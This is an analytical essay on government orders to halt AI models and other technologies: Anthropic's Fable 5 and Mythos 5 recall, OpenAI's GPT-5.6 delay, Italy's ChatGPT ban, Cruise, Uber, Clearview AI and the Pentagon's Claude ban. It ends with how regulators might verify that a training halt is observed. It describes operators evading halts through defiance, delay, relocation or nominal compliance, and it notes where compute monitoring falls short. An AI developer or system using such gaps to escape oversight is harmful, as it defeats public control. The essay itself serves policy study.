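On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to around 100 American organisations, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Four days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

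The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic described no change to the underlying model. It says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to see why the old ones justified a recall.

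Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to future models, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and compute for joint research. Besides the repair, the government therefore gained concessions that included closer pre-release testing, which its own executive order had left voluntary. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic relied on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors would pay less for a company whose best products the government might switch off at any time.

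### GPT-5.6 was a request

A July AFP story carried by ARY News, *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026), says the government blocked new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that both companies "voluntarily complied with the orders". That wording fits neither case well, because Anthropic was under a legal order and there is no sign that OpenAI received one.

Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI announced a limited preview "at their request". The company proposed customers and the government gave feedback on the names, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). Sam Altman said he did not object to safety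 testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

Lutnick had phoned Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval, according to sources cited by Tom's Hardware. The call came two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, so Altman had good reason to expect an order if he refused the request.

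CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source said the administration had given the green light, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted". But a week earlier Lutnick had posted that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. A developer who read both statements could not have known whether it needed approval.

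OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). If the White House official was right about the law, OpenAI could legally have refused.

### ChatGPT in Italy

Three years earlier, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had briefly halted ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023 a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and some subscribers' payment details. On 30 March the authority's president used an urgency procedure to order OpenAI, under the GDPR, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, appeared to have no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users'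 ages, and that ChatGPT produced false statements about individuals.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, published the order on 31 March, and OpenAI blocked Italian users that evening. OpenAI had 20 days to say how it would address the complaints or face a GDPR fine. On 11 April the Garante listed its conditions for lifting the ban. OpenAI had to publish a clearer privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data for training, offer ways to correct or erase false information, and add an age check. It did most of this by 28 April, and ChatGPT came back after four weeks. The Garante did not require OpenAI to delete or retrain a model.

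OpenAI had little reason to refuse. In December 2024 the authority fined it €15 million over the same practices. OpenAI said it would appeal and complained that the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue over the relevant period, which puts that revenue at about €0.8 million. Even if defying the ban had earned OpenAI all of that revenue, by the earlier inequality a €20 million fine would have deterred it as long as the chance of timely detection was above about 4%. Detection was nearly certain, since anyone in Italy could try the website.

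Many Italians got around the block with virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while the use of such tools rose.

### Cruise's driverless cars

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

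On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a human driver. The department said the cars posed an unreasonable risk to the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety, either of which allows immediate suspension under state regulations. It said Cruise had not shown it footage of the dragging, which it had learned about from another agency. Cruise disputed this at first. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that Cruise staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor connection but had not mentioned the dragging.

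Cruise took its driverless cars off San Francisco's streets the day California suspended its permits. Two days later it stopped driverless operations across the country, which California could not have required. Testing with a human at the wheel remained legal. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise had to convince the department that its cars were safe before it could get the permits back.

Refusal would have been hard to hide and would have gained Cruise very little. Its fares were tiny compared with its losses, which exceeded $700 million in the third quarter of 2023 alone, and the business had value only if regulators let it expand. The state could also have revoked the cars' registrations, as it did when Uber defied it in 2016. But complying did not save Cruise. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November 2023, and the company later paid a $500,000 criminal fine for a false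 report to federal investigators. Cruise never regained its driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### What the operators had in common

| Halt | Legal basis | Time to compliance | Condition for resuming | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Export controls, by private letter | Under five hours | None published; new classifier and promises of cooperation | Fines, prosecution, loss of export rights |
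| GPT-5.6, 2026 | None; a request | Before launch | Government testing | No legal penalty; a likely order |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | GDPR | About a day | Published list of privacy measures | Up to €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| Cruise, 2023 | State driverless-car permits | Same day | Satisfy the department that the cars were safe | Loss of all permits and registrations |

All three companies controlled their services centrally. Anthropic and OpenAI could block users from their own systems, and Cruise could recall its fleet. None had sold customers a copy that would keep working after a withdrawal. Each also had a known person in charge whom officials could call and hold responsible. Officials could therefore deliver their demands easily, though this did not help them persuade Amodei.

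A local presence seems to matter less than having something to lose. OpenAI had no office in Italy or anywhere else in the EU in March 2023, but it wanted European customers, and other European authorities were watching the case. A company that had given up on the European market would have had much less to fear from the Garante.

The halts were also fairly minor. OpenAI lost one country's users for four weeks, Anthropic kept selling its other models, and both companies could expect to resume after limited changes. None of the orders stopped a company from training its next model. Quick obedience in these cases is therefore weak evidence that a developer would obey an order to abandon a training run.

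### Objections to the June order

Anthropic and its critics in Washington agreed that the government should be able to block a dangerous model. Anthropic said so in the statement announcing its compliance, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told MeriTalk that officials must be able to stop deployments in extraordinary situations, but that this decision did not follow a consistent, rules-based process.

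The order was opaque. Anthropic says the letter contained no details about the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The public learned the letter's legal basis only because Bloomberg printed the text on 16 June. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export controls bureau, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

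The order was also selective. The letter covered no OpenAI models, although Anthropic said GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. An official answered that other models fell below the level of Mythos. That distinction is reasonable in principle, but if Anthropic's later tests are right, the Amazon report did not show Fable 5 doing anything that required Mythos-level skill. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom it gave the report, also thought the government had overreacted.

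Many observers suspected a political motive, because Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over its refusal to allow certain military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth made the denial harder to believe by posting that each passing day proved his department was right to throw Anthropic out.

The legal reasoning is also open to challenge. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter relied on a regulation about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet restricted foreigners of every nationality. Under the rules, sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable 5's users receive answers but never see the weights or code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as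 a service outside these rules.

The department's best reply is based on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But according to the essay, the regulations do not treat sharing a compiled program as a release of its source code, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from the program. If a court took the same view of distillation, the department would have had no authority over foreign users inside the country, who were a large part of why Anthropic had to switch the models off for everyone.

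### Does an order like this weaken the next one?

In the short run, the withdrawal order seems to have made companies more cooperative. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted a delay it disliked, and Anthropic offered the government more access than before. The long-term effects could be less favourable.

The clearest risk to this power is a court ruling against it. Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June, and Lutnick lifted it a week later. If judges decide in that case or a later one that access is not an export, Commerce will lose its fastest means of halting a model, and developers who stopped out of fear of it will reconsider. Lifting an order early makes a ruling less likely, which may suit both sides, but it leaves it unclear how strong the power is.

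Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that the directive could discourage developers from being open with the government. That openness matters because officials learned of the jailbreak from Amazon, not through their own monitoring. Anthropic had announced its launch in advance and submitted the model for testing, but the government halted the model anyway. Other developers could reasonably conclude that cooperating had done very little for Anthropic.

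Foreign customers concluded that they could lose access to American models. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. If European hospitals and ministries move to European or open models over the next few years, an American order will reach fewer of the people using AI. American developers will also lose sales abroad, so they will have less to fear from losing export rights.

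### The case for acting within hours

The government's strongest defence is that a jailbreak of a public model can spread as fast as people can share a prompt. Security experts told the *Financial Times* that a fix would take weeks. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, although Anthropic says the White House never raised this with it. Publishing the technical evidence might have taught others the method. If officials had first tested thoroughly whether weaker models could do the same things, Fable 5 would have stayed online during the tests.

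A mistaken halt also does harm. Hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, and the British MP Al Carns said hospitals in his country had been using it. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pointed out that the controls kept the model from allied governments just when they were supposed to be using it to strengthen their cyber defences. The harm grows each day the halt lasts, and it becomes harder to justify the halt by saying there was no time to investigate.

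Urgency therefore justifies the first few days much better than it justifies all 18. It also doesn't explain the lack of stated reasons. The Garante used an emergency procedure and still published four grounds, then a list of conditions 12 days later. California named the rules it was applying to Cruise and let the company request a hearing. In American federal courts, a restraining order issued without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days unless a judge extends it. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had to defend its order or let it lapse by 26 June.

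## What happened when operators refused to stop?

Clearview AI has ignored European orders to stop collecting images of people's faces for about five years. Uber defied California for a week in December 2016, until the state imposed a penalty that took effect immediately. The Pentagon accepted President Trump's February 2026 order to stop using Anthropic's models but took about seven months to carry it out.

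### Clearview AI in Europe

Clearview's customers, mostly police forces, upload a photo of a face and get back other photos of the same person, with links to where they appeared. The company scrapes the photos from websites and says it has more than 60 billion. Europeans are in the database whether or not Clearview sells anything in Europe.

Noyb and other privacy groups complained about Clearview to several regulators in 2021. That year the French authority told the company to stop collecting data on people in France and delete what it had. Clearview did not reply, and a year later it did not attend its sanction hearing, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025). Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 under the GDPR and ordered it to delete their residents' data. France also set a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay,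 and in 2023 it billed Clearview another €5.2 million.

The Dutch authority went furthest. In a decision dated 16 May 2024, it fined Clearview €30.5 million and issued four orders that in effect require the company to cease its current operations in the EU, according to the Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024). NL Times reported that Clearview would owe periodic penalties of up to €5.1 million in total if it disobeyed the orders. Periodic penalties are supposed to make a company owe more the longer it defies an order. Because the Dutch penalties are capped at about a sixth of the fine, a company that has reached the cap can carry on without incurring more of them.

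Clearview's chief legal officer called the Dutch regulator's decision "unlawful" and "unenforceable", according to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*. He argued that the GDPR did not apply because the company had no place of business or customers in the EU. Yet Clearview never formally objected to the decision and so lost the right to appeal, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. Clearview would probably have appealed if it had expected to pay the fine.

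Clearview had good reason to expect that it would not have to pay the Greek fine. When a company ignores a fine in Greece, the tax authority can seize its local bank accounts or property, but Clearview has none there or anywhere else in the EU. To reach its assets in the United States, the Greek state would need an American court to enforce the fine. No treaty requires American courts to do so, and they generally refuse to collect penalties for foreign governments. A 2021 study for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, had already warned that GDPR fines might be unenforceable abroad.

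The Greek authorities struggled even to deliver the decision. The GDPR requires foreign companies that process Europeans' data to appoint a representative in the EU, but Clearview never did, so Greece tried to serve the papers through its consulate in New York. Solomon found that the consulate recorded in September 2024 that "no representative showed up to receive it". Italy also tried its New York consulate and heard nothing back. Italy's state lawyers recommended hiring an American law firm.

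Clearview's lack of a European headquarters also divided enforcement among national regulators. A company with a European headquarters normally deals with one lead regulator, whose decision covers the whole EU. Because Clearview had no such headquarters, each national authority could act only for people in its own country, as heise online's *Clearview* explains. Several regulators therefore brought separate cases against the same database, and none could order the company to remove all Europeans from it.

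By April 2025, Clearview had not paid any of the fines, according to an investigation by Solomon and the Italian newsroom IrpiMedia. TRT World's *Austria becomes latest battleground against Clearview AI* reported in October 2025 that the fines were still unpaid, and no payment has become public since.

Some Greek officials never expected the €20 million fine to be paid. "We don't expect to get the payment," one told Solomon, describing the fine as a strategy of "name and shame". The authority had considered a reprimand but chose the maximum fine for its symbolic weight.

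### What the European orders did change

The orders may have helped keep Clearview out of the European market. According to Solomon, people in the EU seem able to reach its search tool only through a virtual private network. Regulators can also punish European customers, who do have local assets. Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using Clearview, and the Dutch authority warned that any Dutch organisation using it could expect a heavy fine. A ruling that Clearview breaks the law is useful in those cases even if nobody can collect the fine from Clearview itself.

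But Clearview kept the photos in its database. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said that the company could not delete French residents' data because a photo does not show whether someone lives in France. In June 2026, Anthropic similarly could not tell which of its users were foreign, and it cut off everyone. Clearview could likewise have stopped scraping until it found a way to leave Europeans out. Anthropic acted differently largely because it faced penalties it could not escape.

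Clearview has made concessions where courts had jurisdiction over it, and an Illinois privacy law affected its business more than four European fines did. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union had brought under that law, which covers biometric data. Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies in the United States and, for five years, to any customer in Illinois, including the police.

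European regulators have few ways to get US help against Clearview. The French authority has reportedly approached the US Federal Trade Commission, but the commission does not have to help. Clearview's clients include US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and the Trump administration tends to treat foreign penalties on American technology companies as unfair.

Britain is the only European country where Clearview has contested its punishment in court. In 2022 the Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million and ordered it to delete the data of people in the UK. A tribunal ruled in October 2023 that the commissioner had no jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal largely reversed that ruling on 6 October 2025. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge on 19–21 October 2026, according to Rijo (2026), *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*.

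Clearview denies that it monitors anyone's behaviour and also argues that the law exempts work done for foreign states. Its lawyer told the court, Burt reported, that 190 of its 236 clients are police, federal investigative or military bodies and that the rest also work in law enforcement or national security. Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the commissioner, replies that only states can claim that kind of protection.

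Clearview told the court that obeying the deletion order would put it out of business. If so, complying would lose it the whole company, which is worse than a £7.5 million fine even if Britain could collect it. A win in the Court of Appeal would confirm the commissioner's authority, but he would still have to enforce the order against a company in New York.

### Uber in San Francisco

On 14 December 2016 Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco, each with an employee behind the wheel to take over if needed. California required a permit to test autonomous cars on public roads. Twenty companies already had one, and the application cost $150, but Uber had not applied. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles wrote to the company the same day, telling it to stop until it had a permit and threatening to seek an injunction if it continued.

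Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving programme, replied that the rule did not cover his cars. State law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive without a person's active physical control or monitoring. He said Uber's cars needed monitoring, much like a Tesla on Autopilot. By that reading, almost no company testing in California would have needed a permit, since their test cars also carried human monitors. He told reporters on 16 December that the rides would continue, and the state attorney general's office threatened to sue.

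On 21 December, the California Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars, saying it had issued them improperly because the cars had not been marked as test vehicles. Uber ended the rides that day.

The revocation worked partly because it avoided the argument over what "autonomous" meant. An unregistered car can't legally use a public road, no matter how it is driven, and any police officer can enforce that. The department could also act without a judge, whereas an injunction would have required a hearing on the point Uber disputed. It also made it easy for Uber to return to the road by inviting the company to apply for a permit, which the department said could take less than 72 hours to issue.

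Uber lost very little by refusing for a week. It paid no fine and got a lot of publicity, some of it bad. On the first day a camera filmed one of the cars running a red light. Uber blamed the human driver, but *The New York Times* reported two months later, citing internal documents and employees, that the car had been driving itself. A permit would have required Uber to report crashes and when a human had to take over. Uber may have had a stronger reason to avoid that requirement than to avoid the $150 fee.

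### The cars moved to Arizona

The day after California revoked the registrations, Uber loaded the cars onto trucks bound for Arizona. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed them "with open arms and wide open roads". The state did not require a testing permit, and by February 2017 the cars were carrying passengers in Tempe. Uber came under California's rules in March, when it obtained a permit there, but most of the testing had moved elsewhere.

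On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was wheeling a bicycle across the road. Governor Doug Ducey suspended the company's testing eight days later, and Uber closed its Arizona programme in May. California's permit system might not have prevented the death, because it relied more on disclosure and a trained driver than on proof that the software was safe. But by moving its cars to Arizona after California objected, Uber had shifted the risk to people whose government had not objected.

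Relocation would protect the issuer's own population less if the operator ran an online AI service. Once Uber's cars were in Arizona, they could not hit anyone in San Francisco. But a chatbot hosted in another country can still serve users in the country it left, and a model that finds software vulnerabilities can attack computers anywhere. A company that rents servers in several countries could also move a running service quickly by copying the model's weights. A large training run would be much harder to move, since few places have enough chips and power. A halt on training can therefore withstand the threat of relocation for longer than a halt on a service, as long as the countries with suitable data centres do not compete for the operator as Arizona did.

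### The president tells agencies to stop using Claude

In early 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI model Claude because of a contract dispute, rather than a dangerous capability. Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February, and it refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court's account.

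About an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology. He also gave agencies six months to phase it out, as FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reported. An agency could have read the post as requiring it to stop either that day or by late August.

Hegseth then announced that he was labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. He wrote that no military contractor could "conduct any commercial activity" with the company, although Anthropic would keep serving his department for the time being, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The formal decisions followed in March under two procurement laws. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's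 products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, by 2 September.

An order from the president to his own agencies should be among the easiest to enforce. He can dismiss the people in charge, the agencies cannot move abroad to escape him, and they lose no profits by complying.

### Civilian agencies stopped within days

Several civilian agencies did not wait six months to stop using Claude. The Department of Health and Human Services told staff almost at once that it was disabling Claude. The State Department switched its internal chatbot to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 within days, according to NDTV Profit's *US State Department Turns To OpenAI Chatbot*. At the Treasury, about 100 engineers had been coding with Claude, and a spokesman said moving them to other tools had "proceeded easily", according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*.

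Agencies could stop quickly if they had built their systems to run on several models, as the State Department had with its chatbot. The Secret Service used Claude to write code, and its chief information officer said the models were "easy to change out", according to FedScoop's *Secret Service ditches Anthropic's Claude*. NASA had two chatbots based on Claude with no obvious replacement ready.

Even an easy switch had a drawback. The State Department's replacement model had information only up to May 2024, according to TechRadar's *‘Anthropic’s Claude models are no longer available’*.

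By September some agencies were buying Claude again. The Federal Communications Commission had ordered it in May and July, and the Energy Department's top technology official said that "everybody wants" it, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). Will (2026) reported in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* that the company had extended its $1 offer to the whole government to 31 October. A federal judge had suspended the president's ban while Anthropic's lawsuit went ahead, so these agencies were not necessarily defying him.

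### The military took about seven months

The Pentagon depended on Claude far more than the civilian agencies did. Anthropic was the first frontier developer whose models were used on classified work. Claude also ran inside Maven, which the data company Palantir operates and the military uses to organise intelligence and identify possible targets. The day after Trump's order, the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

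In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations off Anthropic products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 10 September, after the 180 days had ended, the department's research chief, Emil Michael, said the move was about 90% complete. He added that the work on Maven had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

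The BBC's sources contradict Michael. Former officials and contractors said the Pentagon was still using Claude in the last week of September, including in operations against Iran, and several said it was embedded in Maven. When the BBC asked, the Pentagon said on 5 October that it had stopped all use, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Michael may have been describing only part of Maven, or the sources may have had out-of-date information. Outsiders can't tell, because the systems are classified.

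Some military users had meanwhile adopted newer Anthropic models. According to reports from April onwards, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model. One of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon employees had used Mythos models throughout the dispute. A transition period gives users time to replace what they already have, so adopting a new model from the banned supplier is hard to describe as part of one.

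The order also didn't stop officials from using Claude at home. One official told Vincent that they paid for Claude themselves and could do in 20 minutes at home what would take four hours on government systems. If any of that was government work, the ban had moved it to a computer that the department could not monitor.

Private contractors moved faster than the Pentagon. Within days, an investor in defence start-ups said that companies in his portfolio were already replacing Claude, according to Capital Brief. He said they interpreted the requirements very strictly because they depended on large defence contracts. They went further than the law required, since a contractor has to remove Anthropic's products only after a contracting officer gives specific written direction, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. A contractor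 that misread the requirements could lose its main customer, while the Pentagon's own staff faced no comparable loss for missing the deadline set by Hegseth, who ran the department.

### Two courts disagreed

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in northern California, ruled the government-wide ban unlawful. She found that the administration had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, denied it proper notice, and not followed the required process, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). She also struck down one of the two supply-chain designations and the boycott Hegseth had imposed on contractors.

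The government's own conduct counted against it. Lin pointed out that officials were discussing sensitive work with Anthropic involving Mythos, and wrote that this was not "consistent with a genuine fear" that the company would sabotage its software. If the issuer of a call to halt makes exceptions for uses it favours, a court may treat them as evidence that it never believed in the danger.

Anthropic lost in the other court, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The law behind that designation covers manipulation by "any person", while the law behind the first concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The majority held that Anthropic could pose a risk without hostile intent, because the way it trained Claude might limit how the military could use it. The judges excused the Pentagon's failure to follow required procedures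 as harmless error.

The Pentagon may therefore keep excluding Claude from its systems and defence contracts, while the wider ban remains blocked. Anthropic has challenged the appeals ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (13 November 2026). The decision in Washington probably did little to speed up the Pentagon's move, since Michael had already said it would be complete by the end of September.

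### Defiance, delay, relocation and nominal compliance

| Operator | Demand and legal basis | Operator's answer | What the issuer did next | What stopped the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI | European orders to stop collecting and delete data, under the GDPR | Denied that the law applied; mostly ignored the proceedings | Fined it about €100 million, threatened customers, considered action against managers | Nothing has stopped the collection; the company says it has no EU customers |
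| Uber | California's demand to stop testing without a permit | Denied that the rule applied and kept driving | Revoked 16 registrations after a week | Loss of the registrations, but only in California |
| US civilian agencies | Presidential ban on Anthropic's products | Many stopped within days | Defended the ban in court and lost | The order itself, until a judge blocked it |
| The Pentagon | The same ban, plus a designation under procurement law | Agreed, but kept using Claude past the deadline | Let the deadline slip | Replacement by other models, after about seven months |

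Clearview and Uber both openly defied calls to stop, so detecting noncompliance was not the problem. Each also claimed that the law did not apply to it. Even a weak claim of this kind helps an operator, because customers and investors can see the company as a party to a legal dispute rather than as a lawbreaker, and a court may take years to settle the dispute. Clearview's case in Britain has lasted more than four years.

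Delay is harder to judge, since a stalling operator gives the same reasons as one with a real engineering problem. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a former defence official, told the BBC that removing an integrated model "can be painful". The Treasury's coders could switch in days, but nobody would want the military to replace a targeting system that fast during a war. Both had the same six-month limit. Separate deadlines for each system would have made it clearer which delays were necessary. They would also have forced the issuer to find out where the model was in use, which the Pentagon may not have fully known at the start.

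Under nominal compliance, the operator says it has stopped but continues the activity in another form. This could explain the conflicting accounts of Maven. Clearview has also shown an interest in appearing to comply. It told Hamburg's data protection authority that it had deleted certain data, although it maintains that EU regulators have no power over it and that it can't identify residents of a particular country. A regulator that can't inspect the database can't check what Clearview deleted.

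An operator can combine these responses. Uber first defied California, then relocated when that failed. A frontier developer facing a long halt might comply in public, delay halting the systems that matter most to it, and move some of the work abroad. Whoever called the halt would then need both inspections and help from other countries.

### What refusal costs the issuer

When an order goes unenforced, other operators draw different conclusions about the issuer. Clearview has avoided its fines, but Google, Amazon and Meta have little reason to expect the same because they have large European businesses. A company with no assets in the EU has more reason to expect it. Privacy experts told Solomon that PimEyes, another facial recognition service, which they believe is registered in Belize, also claims to be beyond the reach of European enforcement.

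The Greek authority may have made this worse by choosing a maximum fine over a reprimand, which would have condemned Clearview without promising a punishment. The authority then had to admit that it could not begin to collect the fine. The fine did establish that Clearview's conduct was among the most serious breaches, which may still discourage customers.

California gained credibility from its dispute, although it lost a test fleet to another state. It answered a refusal within a week, with a penalty that was very easy to impose. When it suspended Cruise's permits seven years later, Cruise took its cars off the streets the same day. Cruise had no reason to think California was bluffing, though it might have obeyed anyway because it needed regulators' approval to expand.

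Enforcement against a foreign operator can also provoke the operator's government. In December 2025 the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the EU's rules for online platforms, from entering the United States. It accused him and four others of pressing American platforms to censor speech. A European regulator that wanted to halt an American frontier model would have to expect at least as strong a reaction. EU fines under the AI Act are easier to collect from OpenAI or Google than from Clearview, but collecting them could have serious political consequences.

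### Making managers personally liable

In October 2025, after Clearview had left fines unpaid for years, noyb asked Austrian prosecutors to bring a criminal case against the company and its managers. The GDPR lets member states add their own criminal penalties, and Austria has made some breaches a crime. Noyb argues that prosecutors can act against people as well as companies and can use EU-wide procedures. Its founder, Max Schrems, observed that countries already run cross-border criminal cases over stolen bicycles. No charges have become public.

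The Dutch authority raised a similar idea in 2024, when it said it would investigate whether it could fine Clearview's directors. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, argued that directors are liable if they know of a violation, have the authority to stop it and fail to do so. That test suits a halt order well because directors who have received one can't claim ignorance of it, as they often can of their engineers' work. It also gives a company an incentive to make sure nobody is available to accept the order.

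An executive who faces prison may change course quickly. French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram, when he landed near Paris in August 2024. Prosecutors accused him of complicity in crimes committed by people using the app. About a month later, Telegram announced that it would respond to valid legal requests by giving authorities the internet addresses and phone numbers of users who broke its rules. Telegram had resisted such requests for years, so the arrest was probably a major reason for the change.

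French police could arrest Durov because he came to France. The Austrian offence carries at most one year in prison, which is just enough for a European arrest warrant. But the extradition agreement between the EU and the United States covers only offences punishable by more than a year in both countries, so Austria probably could not have Clearview's managers sent from New York even if it convicted them. Noyb itself says that they would be at risk mainly if they travelled to Europe, a restriction that people who run an American company with American customers can tolerate.

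The heads of frontier developers are more exposed, since their companies have European offices and they regularly meet ministers and customers there, so a European warrant would seriously inconvenience them. However, the government that issued it would have to be willing to arrest the head of a company whose models its hospitals and ministries might use, and to accept a dispute with Washington. The threat is much easier to carry out in the executive's own country. For example, the 20-year sentences in the Sanders–Casar bill would apply to American executives without extradition.

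A state can require a foreign company to keep a representative within its reach, but the company may withdraw that person. In August 2024 a Brazilian judge threatened to arrest the local legal representative of X, Elon Musk's social network, for failing to obey orders to block accounts. X closed its Brazilian office, and the court blocked the service instead.

Criminal liability may also fall on someone who did not make the decisions. After the death in Tempe, an Arizona prosecutor concluded in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. Prosecutors did charge Rafaela Vasquez, the employee behind the wheel, who according to investigators had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Unless the law specified in advance which executive was responsible if a company broke a halt on AI, prosecutors might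 find it easiest to charge the engineer who had started the training run.

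## Can outsiders tell whether a halt is being observed?

Anyone in San Francisco could see that Uber's cars were still on the road, and Clearview is open about its database. A developer that secretly continued a training run would be much harder to catch. Outsiders can already confirm that a company has withdrawn a product, and inspectors with physical access can confirm that a data centre has shut down. But nobody can yet reliably confirm that chips still serving customers are not also training a new model, and small-scale research may leave no trace outside the company doing it.

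Verification methods differ mainly in how much access they need. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten. A government can use some of them without the suspected country's permission. Others work only if that country admits inspectors or if chip manufacturers change their products. Most research assumes that the cheat is a well-funded state. A regulator checking a company in its own country has an easier task, because it can get search warrants and prosecute managers who lie to inspectors.

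### What outsiders can see without permission

Satellites can photograph a large data centre, and infrared cameras can detect its heat. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what governments tell it about their nuclear sites and to plan inspections. An image can show roughly how big a data centre is and whether it is running, but not whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Governments can also build data centres underground or disguise them.

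An authority that knows how much electricity a data centre draws can estimate how many operations its chips are performing. Wasil and colleagues consider this plausible but unproven, and expect rough measurements to catch only large violations. A site with 37,000 H100 chips draws nearly 50 megawatts, about as much as 40,000 American homes. Sixteen H100s draw about as much as 17 homes, too little to notice on a city's power grid.

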